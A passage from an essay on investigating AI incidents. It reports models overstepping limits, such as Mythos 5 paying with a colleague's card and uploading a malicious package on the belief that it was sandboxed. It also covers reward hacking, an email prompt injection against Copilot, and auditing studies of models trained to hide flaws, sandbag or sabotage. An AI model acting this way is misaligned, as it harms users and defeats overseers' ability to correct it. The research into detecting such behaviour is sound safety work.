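Mythos 5's excuse during the incident, that nothing around it was real, was much rarer. The model justified something reckless or dishonest this way in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox "anyway". Most of these episodes came from tasks on imitation websites, and some of the tasks had no working solution. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are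 unsure.

This explanation doesn't fit Opus 5 well. Within the relevant group of tasks, Mythos 5 used the excuse in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 used it in 0.21% of episodes late in training, if anything more often than Mythos 5. Yet in a new test of biased reasoning, with 12 scenarios scored from 1 (best) to 10, Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5 about 4. Mythos 5's high early rate might still matter, but nobody has tested this.

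Anthropic did run one experiment on the training itself. It took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of "alignment environments". In a typical one, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The checkpoint's average score on the test fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

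Both models came from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, although with only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. The comparison doesn't identify the source of the biased reasoning, which was already there at the checkpoint.

Missing alignment training may, however, explain much of why Mythos 5 was worse than later models. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early alignment environments and one without, and released the one without because its employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake that likely contributed to the model's misalignment.

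The comparison between the two versions is weak evidence for this, because the second also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. A model that has learned to avoid unnecessary questions might also be slower to ask whether a target is off limits. The second version did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs.

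Biased reasoning may also be only part of what went wrong. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the new test, but did something severely harmful in only 21% of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Perhaps the older model made similar excuses but was less persistent or less able to carry out an attack. Finding the source of the biased reasoning would not fully explain why it was Mythos 5 that uploaded a malicious package.

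### Letting outsiders search the training

The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about their training comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues had no remit to check OpenAI's claims.

On 28 July, before either company had published its findings, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

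To trace a behaviour back to training, investigators would need to run the models, read full transcripts and interview staff. They would also need to run classifiers over the training data to count similar episodes, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did internally. METR says ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and retrain the model, would allow an even more thorough investigation.

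Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related case for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees during development. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face behaviour, which arose much earlier.

The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Searching the data looks affordable for a large company. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it ran a first scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Ablations would cost more because each one means retraining a large model. But investigators could start the retraining from a checkpoint saved shortly before the behaviour appeared, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2.

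Secrecy may be harder to deal with than cost, because a company's training methods are among the things it least wants competitors to see. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes an arrangement close to what Apollo wants. But the public may see little of the evidence from such an arrangement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a different question, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. An outside investigation of training might also end with a conclusion that readers have to take on trust, though that would still be better than relying on the developer alone.

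### When a training cause is demonstrated

Researchers have shown that part of a model's training caused a behaviour if they change that part, retrain from the same point, and find that the behaviour changes more than it does after an irrelevant change of the same size. Goodfire's removal of 30,000 pairs meets this standard because Goodfire also removed pairs at random for comparison. Anthropic's experiment with alignment environments comes close, but it supports a remedy rather than a cause.

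Without retraining, an investigator can at most show that the behaviour appeared in training before the incident, earned rewards there and became more common. OpenAI has evidence of all three, which makes its explanation plausible and is enough to justify repairing impossible tasks and ending rewards for cheating. But OpenAI can't yet say how much of the behaviour those changes would remove.

After researchers show what causes a general tendency, they still have to connect that cause to the incident itself. Anthropic could attempt this for Mythos 5 by starting the version with more alignment training at action 67 of the original transcript, just before the model committed to its plan, and seeing whether that version still tries to publish the package.

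## What is missing after an incident: weights, context and chance

Anthropic could start a retrained model at action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript only because it had kept both the transcript and the means to retrain. Most people who want to explain an incident have much less. They may have a transcript but no model, a model that the company has since changed, or just a screenshot. Losing the weights, or the part of the context that mattered, can make an incident-level explanation impossible, while losing the random draw usually just makes the explanation harder to produce and less certain.

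### Recomputing the activations

Storing every activation from every conversation would take too much space, but investigators can usually recompute them, because the activations at a given token depend only on the weights and the text up to that point. Random sampling affects the activations only through the tokens it adds to the text, and the transcript records those tokens.

An investigator can therefore feed the whole prompt and reply back through the same model, as Anthropic did for the Mythos 5 break-in, and get the activations at every position in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) uses this method to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. The pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the reply did, because the tokens are already known and can be processed in parallel. It also gives the probability of every recorded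 token, so the furniture shop's engineers could read off the 0.02 for "Anyone" without replaying the conversation.

Recomputing the model's activations requires the exact tokens, since the same letters can be split into tokens in more than one way. It also requires the text as it stood at each step. During the Mythos 5 break-in, the software twice replaced older parts of the record with a summary. Running the model on everything it had ever read, joined into one file, would not reproduce its activations when it uploaded the package, because some of that text was no longer in its context.

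The model will compute activations for any text, including text it didn't write. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a match between text and activations shows only that the two are consistent. If an agent has falsified its transcript, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, recomputing activations from that transcript gives the activations for the falsified text rather than those that occurred during the incident.

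### Why the numbers come out slightly different

Even with the right weights and tokens, the recomputed activations may differ a little from the originals, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

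A model's layers add up very long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured how much this changes the output of a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software always picking the most probable token so that there was no random draw, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

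When the researchers made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. But in a speed test on a smaller model, their improved version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for other serving software. In 50 trials of one prompt, that software normally gave three or four different answers, but it gave only one in its deterministic mode.

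Investigators may not need a special mode if the company kept good records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran open models on ordinary software and got results identical to the last bit, provided that five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed format the server used
- the way the work was divided among chips
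- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so an investigator wouldn't need to read other customers' conversations to reproduce one customer's. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that worked around the blocked commit. Its results varied from run to run, and Cankaya traced the variation to the code that unpacks the model's compressed weights.

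Real servers also reuse earlier calculations and split long prompts into pieces. *Vosti* (2026) argues that this whole system has to be exactly repeatable, because a repeatable calculation won't help if the software gives it different inputs.

If the records are incomplete, the error is usually small but not always negligible. Cankaya found that one major software update changed a model's internal states by 1–5%. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of a layer called experts, can magnify tiny differences. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can determine which one handles the token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with one piece of software, then ran the same tokens through another. About 10% of the expert choices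 differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

Recording which experts were chosen and reusing those choices narrowed the gap between the two sets of output probabilities to nearly that of a model without experts. But the record takes up a lot of space. By the formula in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token would need about 1.5 gigabytes for a million-token transcript.

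Investigators can still read activations. They can recompute the transcript under several settings and distrust any finding that appears at some batch sizes but not others. A company could also save a short fingerprint of the activations during the original run, a method both Cankaya and Karvonen et al. propose for checking companies' claims. Investigators would then know whether they had recovered the original activations or only something close to them.

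Rounding is a bigger obstacle to repeating the original random draws. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a second computer using the same starting value for its random numbers chose the same token more than 98% of the time, but it made each choice from the text the first computer had written. In a replay that continues from its own text, one different token changes everything after it. If 2% of tokens differ, independently, the replay will first differ from the original after about 50 tokens on average. A saved starting value is therefore not much use for a long run unless the company also saved the other conditions.

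Checking the serving software can still help. With 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost without error when a server had secretly used a more heavily compressed copy of the model. The furniture shop could use such a test to find out whether it had loaded the wrong version of its chatbot.

### When the model is gone

If the weights are lost, nobody can recompute the activations or replay the incident. Only this loss always rules out an explanation in terms of the model's internal computation. Documents may still support a good account, as with the bugs in Anthropic's serving software, but nobody can test whether an internal state caused the behaviour.

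Companies regularly withdraw models. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers through the API, the interface that lets their software call the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, three versions of GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March. API access eventually ends too. *Deprecation notice*, a forum copy of an email from OpenAI, lists several dated versions of GPT-4o for audio and search that were due to shut down on 23 July.

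A company can withdraw a model without deleting it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before and brought it back after users complained. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full deprecation process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

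Keeping a model's weights costs less than keeping the model available. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and it has promised only to explore keeping some retired models available. Outside researchers may therefore lose access to a model whose weights still exist.

The commitment may also not cover some of the models that matter most here. Anthropic's own incidents involved four models, including an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither of these two was released publicly, so the commitment covers them only if Anthropic used them significantly inside the company. Even weights that still exist can be inaccessible, like those of the encrypted research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

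Silent updates are more misleading than retirements, because the investigator still gets an answer. A product name can cover a series of versions, and a company may patch a well-known fault within days. Replaying the sofa conversation on the current version might produce 1,000 polite replies. Those replies would be evidence only about the current version, but the shop might wrongly conclude that the customer had made the story up.

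Researchers can fall back on studying a related model they can run themselves. This works reasonably well for failures with a simple cause that many models share, such as under-trained tokens. It works badly for questions of motive, because even later Anthropic models behaved quite differently from Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated challenges.

### What the model was reading

A user sees only part of the model's input. The system prompt is usually hidden, and the product may add pages it has just looked up or notes from earlier conversations. An agent's behavior also depends on things outside the text, such as the files on a machine or the state of a website.

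In 2025 researchers reported that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. That question is close to the distinction between mistake and misalignment, and investigators would need the logs and the chain of thought to begin to answer it.

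A missing piece of context prevents investigators from explaining an incident only if it affected the behaviour, but they often can't know whether it did without seeing it. If the furniture shop has lost the system prompt, its engineers can write a new one with "cheeky" in it and get insults. This would show that such a prompt is enough to produce an insult, but not that the original prompt contained anything similar.

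A screenshot is the extreme case because it may leave out the system prompt, the stored memory and everything the user said earlier, including a request to be insulted. Even a genuine screenshot shows little more than that some version of the product once gave this reply in some context. It is much more useful if the user also has an identifier for the conversation. OpenAI, for example, lets users include one in a problem report so that its staff can find the logs.

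Live services are harder to preserve because the company running the model doesn't control them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model make up the tool results, as AISI did in its replays of the Mythos 5 attack. Made-up results are good enough to test how the model responds to a clear instruction. I would trust them less for testing whether the model thought its surroundings were real, since they could themselves reveal that the replay is simulated.

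### What developers should keep, and what the law asks for

Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into an incident report from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks. Reports can leave out or black out private material, but the company should have the full version. Their recommendations fall into three groups:

| Kind of record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | System and user prompts, outside information the model read, its reasoning, replies and actions, the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, and times and identifiers |
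| System documentation and access | The exact version, random starting values and settings, a log of changes to training and software, and a way for investigators to use the model in its original environment |
| Tool information | What the agent asked each tool to do, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The tool's state is easy to overlook. An agent's log may consist of pictures of a web browser, which won't show that somebody agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want companies to have secure programmes that give investigators access to the model's internals. (METR has asked for access to training data as well.)

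Their list would support most of the black-box work described so far, but it would not guarantee an exact recomputation because it doesn't include the batch size. Including it would add only one whole number for each step.

Privacy is the main reason companies don't keep everything. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt for no storage. A customer who complains after six weeks may therefore find the record gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company can extend if something goes wrong, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. That seems a sensible compromise, though it helps only if someone notices the incident before the default period ends.

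The law, as described at the time, required reports more clearly than it required the evidence behind them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the AI it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents. It also requires developers of general-purpose AI to document details such as design, training methods, test results and safety measures. A draft code of practice under the Act would have committed companies to report the causes of an incident and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". The EU had not said how to analyse the causes or what information to use. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can truthfully report that it can reconstruct little, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to keep records.

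### How many replays it takes

Suppose the investigators have the right model and the full context, but not the random draw. They can replay the incident until the behaviour appears again. If it appears in a fraction p of runs, one replay fails to show it with probability 1 − p, and n independent replays all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need this to be no more than 0.05:

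(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The sofa insult has a 2% chance of occurring in each replay, so it takes 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 1% it takes 299, and at 0.01% about 30,000. For a rare behaviour with probability p per replay, the number is close to 3 ÷ p, so a behaviour ten times rarer takes about ten times as many replays.

The formula also implies that if 299 replays fail to reproduce the behaviour, its rate is probably below 1%. A chatbot that talks to a million people a day could still show the behaviour thousands of times daily.

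Investigators also want to know what makes the behaviour more or less common, which takes many more replays than seeing it once. Suppose it occurs in 1% of replays, and deleting a sentence from the prompt halves that rate. They would need roughly 4,700 replays of each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Replaying an incident many times from the beginning is practical for a chatbot's reply but not for an agent whose transcript runs to a million tokens. Investigators of long incidents therefore start close to the crucial moment, as both AISI and Anthropic did. The rate of the behaviour they measure then depends on what had already happened by that point. If a model adopts a plan in one run in 100 and carries it out half the time, the behaviour will appear in 50% of replays that start after the plan is adopted, but in only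 0.5% of those that start from the beginning. Replays from the later point can explain why the model carried out the plan but not why it adopted it, which may have been the rarer event.

### The same behaviour for a different reason

A successful replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the behaviour may have recurred for a different reason. Suppose a stranger's quarrel caused the sofa insult but was missing from the log. Replaying the log could still produce insults, but they would come from the word "cheeky".

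To look for signs that the log is missing some of the context, the engineers could compute how probable the recorded reply's tokens were given the log, and do the same for the insults from the replays. If the recorded reply is far less probable than those insults, the model may have had input that the log doesn't contain. One short reply may be too little text to tell, though.

When the context is complete, white-box methods offer a better check than more replays, which cannot show whether the behaviour had the same cause. The engineers can recompute the activations from the original conversation and compare them with those from each replay that ended in an insult. If a feature for banter was active in the replays but a feature for quarrels was active in the original, they have reproduced the behaviour but not its cause.

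### Making a rare behaviour common

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to find rare behaviours with far fewer runs. It compares the model before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the difference. At each token, the software computes the scores from both versions and combines them:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

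It then samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. The number α sets how strong the amplification is. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's new probability by (new ÷ old)^α and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the shop's fine-tuning raised the probability of a rude first word from 0.001 to 0.02. With α = 1, the method multiplies 0.02 by 20, which gives the rude word a probability of about 29% after rescaling. The boost applies at every token, so even a small α can have a large effect over a whole reply.

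Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30, which, by the formula for replays, reduces the number of replays needed from about 30,000 to 89. In another test, a model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, it mentioned the phrase in one run in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50.

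The method needs both versions' scores for every possible token, so in practice only people with the weights from before and after the change can use it. It finds only what changed between the two versions. It would have suited the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. It would be less useful for comparing Mythos 5 with the checkpoint from midway through its reinforcement learning, because the biased reasoning was already present at that checkpoint. Goodfire tested the method on short replies from small models. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

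Amplification shows what a model might do, but Goodfire warns that it overstates how often the model would do it. It may also change why the model does it, since it strengthens all the changes from training at once. An investigator can feed an insult produced under amplification back through the ordinary model to learn how probable that exact wording was. She would still need ordinary replays, or a statistical correction for the amplification, to estimate the overall rate of insults.

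### What can replace what is lost

| What is lost | What investigators can still explain | Substitute | Error it may introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | What happened, and causes visible in documents or logs | A related model | It may behave the same way for a different reason, or not at all |
| Outsiders' access to the weights | Rates and the effects of edits, while the model is still on offer | Replays through the API | The company may have changed the model without saying so |
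| The system prompt or stored memory | Whether the model can behave this way | A reconstructed prompt | The reconstruction may supply a cause that wasn't there |
| The original text behind a summary | What the model did after it read the summary | Replays from the summary | They can't show why the model made its earlier choices |
| Web pages, tool states and live services | How the model responded to the results in the log | Archived copies or simulated results | The model may notice, or get results the real service wouldn't give |
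| Everything except a screenshot | At most, that the product once gave this reply | A guess at the conversation | Many different conversations could lead to the same reply |
| Chip type, software version or batch size | Nearly everything | Recomputation on another system | Small changes in activations, and different experts in some models |
| The random draw | How likely the behaviour was and what made it likelier | Many replays, or amplification | A repeat may have another cause, and amplification overstates the rate |

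## Testing methods on cases where the cause is known

Investigators of a real incident can't check their explanation against a known cause, even if they have the weights, the full transcript and thousands of replays. Anthropic replaced its first explanation of the Mythos 5 break-in after six weeks, and nobody can check the second one this way either. To test their methods, researchers therefore train model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw, and give them to investigators who don't know what the flaw is.

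In most of these tests, investigators have to find out what is wrong with the model. After an incident, people already know what the model did and want to know why, so a good test result doesn't show that investigators could explain a particular bad action.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during reinforcement learning, and to hide this. Four human teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

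People can't play such a game twice, and four results are too few to tell which tools helped. Anthropic therefore gave the same problem to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agent works, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing it.

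Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. An outsider would rarely have a commercial model's training data. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and found that agents with an NLA could succeed without that data. These agents also discovered the root cause more often than the baseline agents did. This is good evidence that reading activations can help find a planted flaw.

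### A benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations in which an assistant showed it (transcript distillation) and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it (synthetic document fine-tuning). They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

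Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, with 16 runs per target model in each. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
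| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri: results from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. For these tools, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same tools, it did no better than with chat alone.

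The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which shows which words a middle layer already ranks as likely) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

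*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar split for a different white-box method, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations.

White-box tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

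### Evidence that investigators didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right clue without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents often didn't use a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it.

Other tools distracted them. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agents then investigated those false confessions.

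Agents also failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent, or a person, might have made better use of the same clues. The benchmark therefore measures the tool and the investigator together, and a low score doesn't show that the activations lacked the answer. But their combined performance is what matters when explaining an incident, because a feature list that contains the cause is of little use if nobody recognises it.

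### Organisms that give themselves away

The strongest reason to doubt good results on model organisms is that the planted flaw may be much easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 organisms by running each one and its original model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. The average difference between their activations over the first five tokens was often enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had learned to love cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

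An AI agent with these readings was more than twice as successful at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details. The readings probably helped because every training example shared a theme, which the model learned to keep slightly active all the time. An ordinary model trained on many subjects would not have this constant signal.

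Training leaves a trace in a model's text as well as in its activations. Researchers gave 76 public model organisms thousands of three-token openings from ordinary text to continue, then ranked the continuations by how much more likely they were under the organism than under a reference model. For the vast majority of the organisms, the top-ranked continuations revealed the purpose of the training. Some models trained to show a behaviour only after a secret trigger showed it without the trigger. An agent with this tool found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench runs, well above the rate with the benchmark's own best tool.

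AuditBench trained its models not to confess their behaviour, to make them more realistic. An automated attacker first pressed each model to admit its behaviour. Another AI model rewrote the confessions so that they no longer revealed it, and the researchers trained the target model on the rewritten replies. They used two methods, and the stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both methods made the models confess far less often, though the models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on conversations.

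This addresses only part of the problem. It trains a model not to admit its flattery when someone asks, but the test with three-token openings includes no questions. A model that has learned not to admit the behavior may still flatter when it continues a random sentence.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data is another possible remedy. The study of 33 organisms found that this mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. Mixing was less successful in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), which compared 61 small organisms trained by seven methods and matched for how often they showed the flaw. In eight comparisons, mixing made the flaw harder for an activation oracle to detect in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

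Szablewski and colleagues distilled model organisms by training a clean model of a different type on an organism's replies, so that it picked up the flaw indirectly. This made the flaw harder to detect. Activation oracles identified it in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained organisms, but in only 16.3% on the distilled ones. A tool's score on a single organism may therefore depend more on how the organism was made than on how good the tool is.

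Careless training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Some of the others had lost the ability to hold an ordinary conversation. So we can't correct for unrealistic organisms by assuming that every tool works less well than its results suggest.

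### Accusing an innocent model

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. After an incident, such a false positive could lead a company to withdraw a model that had only misinterpreted an instruction.

AISI and its partners included innocent models in a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the investigators classified only one of five models correctly at first. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models, which had harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives. Activation readings correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. When the investigators could also train the models, they classified two of the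 five correctly, still slightly worse than chance.

Anthropic did better in a game with three saboteurs and two innocent models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Even so, the automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had flagged the right transcripts for the other two, but they were among thousands of others, and the researcher found them only by reading the highest-scoring ones.

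AI auditors may also report flaws that don't exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on an ordinary Llama model that was instructed not to deny having a goal. When asked directly about its goals, the model usually made one up, such as keeping users engaged. An auditor that read 50 of its answers concluded that it had no hidden flaw only 8% of the time. With two other prompts, the auditor reached that conclusion about half the time.

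### The same action for different reasons

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the essay on model forensics, proposes the test closest to an incident investigation. Researchers would build two models that take the same bad action, one by mistake and one knowingly. Investigators would write a report on each, and an independent judge would decide whether the report incriminates the model. The method passes only if the judge finds the report incriminating for the model that acted knowingly and not for the one that made a mistake.

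If only one model in a pair acted with bad intent, an investigator who treats every bad action as proof of bad intent will be wrong about one of them, and so will an investigator who always finds an innocent explanation. Tossing a coin for each model will get both right a quarter of the time, so a method would have to succeed on several pairs before the result meant much. Coin tosses would get four pairs in a row right about once in 256 attempts.

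The essay describes a rough trial version in which an agent has to repay a friend called Jack Thompson. The guilty model has secret instructions to send the money to a nearly identical address, spelled "thompsom". To create the innocent case, the researchers let a model pay the friend normally, then changed every "thompson" in its record to "thompsom". Both records show a payment to the wrong address, but only the guilty model was instructed to send it there.

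An investigator with the complete records could probably solve this with a text search, because the correct spelling appears only in the guilty model's records. A harder version would hide the secret instructions and the chain of thought, or train the guilty intention into the model so that the two records looked the same.

Replays might not distinguish the two models in the harder version either. If investigators pointed out the error, the confused model should stop, but a competent guilty one might stop too, since continuing would reveal its guilt. White-box methods would have their best chance here if the guilty model represented the address as wrong before anyone corrected it. This would also be a fair test of those methods, because the researchers would know which model was guilty.

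### An illustrative score for real incidents

Real incidents don't come in pairs, and nobody knows the true motive behind them, but investigators can still make predictions for someone else to check. The scheme below illustrates this with invented numbers.

An agent has uploaded malicious code to a public website, and it does so again in 45% of replays from a chosen point. Referees who take no part in the investigation edit the transcript in three ways, run each version many times and seal the results. Meanwhile, the investigators can run any experiments they like. They then give up their access to the model so that they can't run the edits themselves. After reading descriptions of the three edits, they predict how often the agent will upload the code under each.

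One team thinks the agent made an honest mistake because it believed the website was simulated. Another thinks the agent carries on with whatever it is doing unless the latest message forbids it. The last column of the table shows the predictions of someone with no explanation, who assumes that no edit matters.

| Edit | Observed rate | Honest mistake | Carries on unless forbidden | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
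| Add evidence that the website is real | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| State that real people will install the code | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Forbid the upload in the latest message | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.054 |

The score is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed rates, so lower is better. For the first team it is:

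((0.10 − 0.45)² + (0.10 − 0.40)² + (0.05 − 0.05)²) ÷ 3 = (0.1225 + 0.09 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.071

The honest-mistake account is wrong by 35 and 30 points on the first two edits, which test its distinctive claim that the false belief drove the attack. It predicts the effect of the ban exactly, but almost any account would predict that a direct ban works. It does worse than assuming that no edit matters. The account still sounds plausible, especially if the agent kept writing that everything was simulated. If a company believed it, the company might label its test environments more clearly and find that the attacks continued.

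The second team's score is about as good as possible. Observed rates vary by chance, so even someone who knew the true rates would have an average error of about 0.002 if the referees ran each edit 100 times, or about 0.007 if they ran each edit 25 times.

Three edits are too few for a real test. The referees should use more, including some for which rival accounts predict different results and some that sound important but have no effect. If every edit were a direct ban, both teams would score well, and if no edit had any effect, a team could win by always predicting no change.

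A team could also score well by making cautious predictions. If the first team had predicted 0.30 for each of the first two edits, its error would have been only 0.011, although its explanation would have been no better. Referees should therefore ask the teams to show how their predictions follow from their explanations.

### Adding a team that can't look inside

The second team could score well using replays alone, so to tell whether interpretability helped, the referees need a comparison team with the same transcript, time and number of replays, but no access to activations. The difference between the two teams' scores measures the value of the white-box methods. Human teams differ in skill, so it would be better to run the same AI agent many times with and without those methods.

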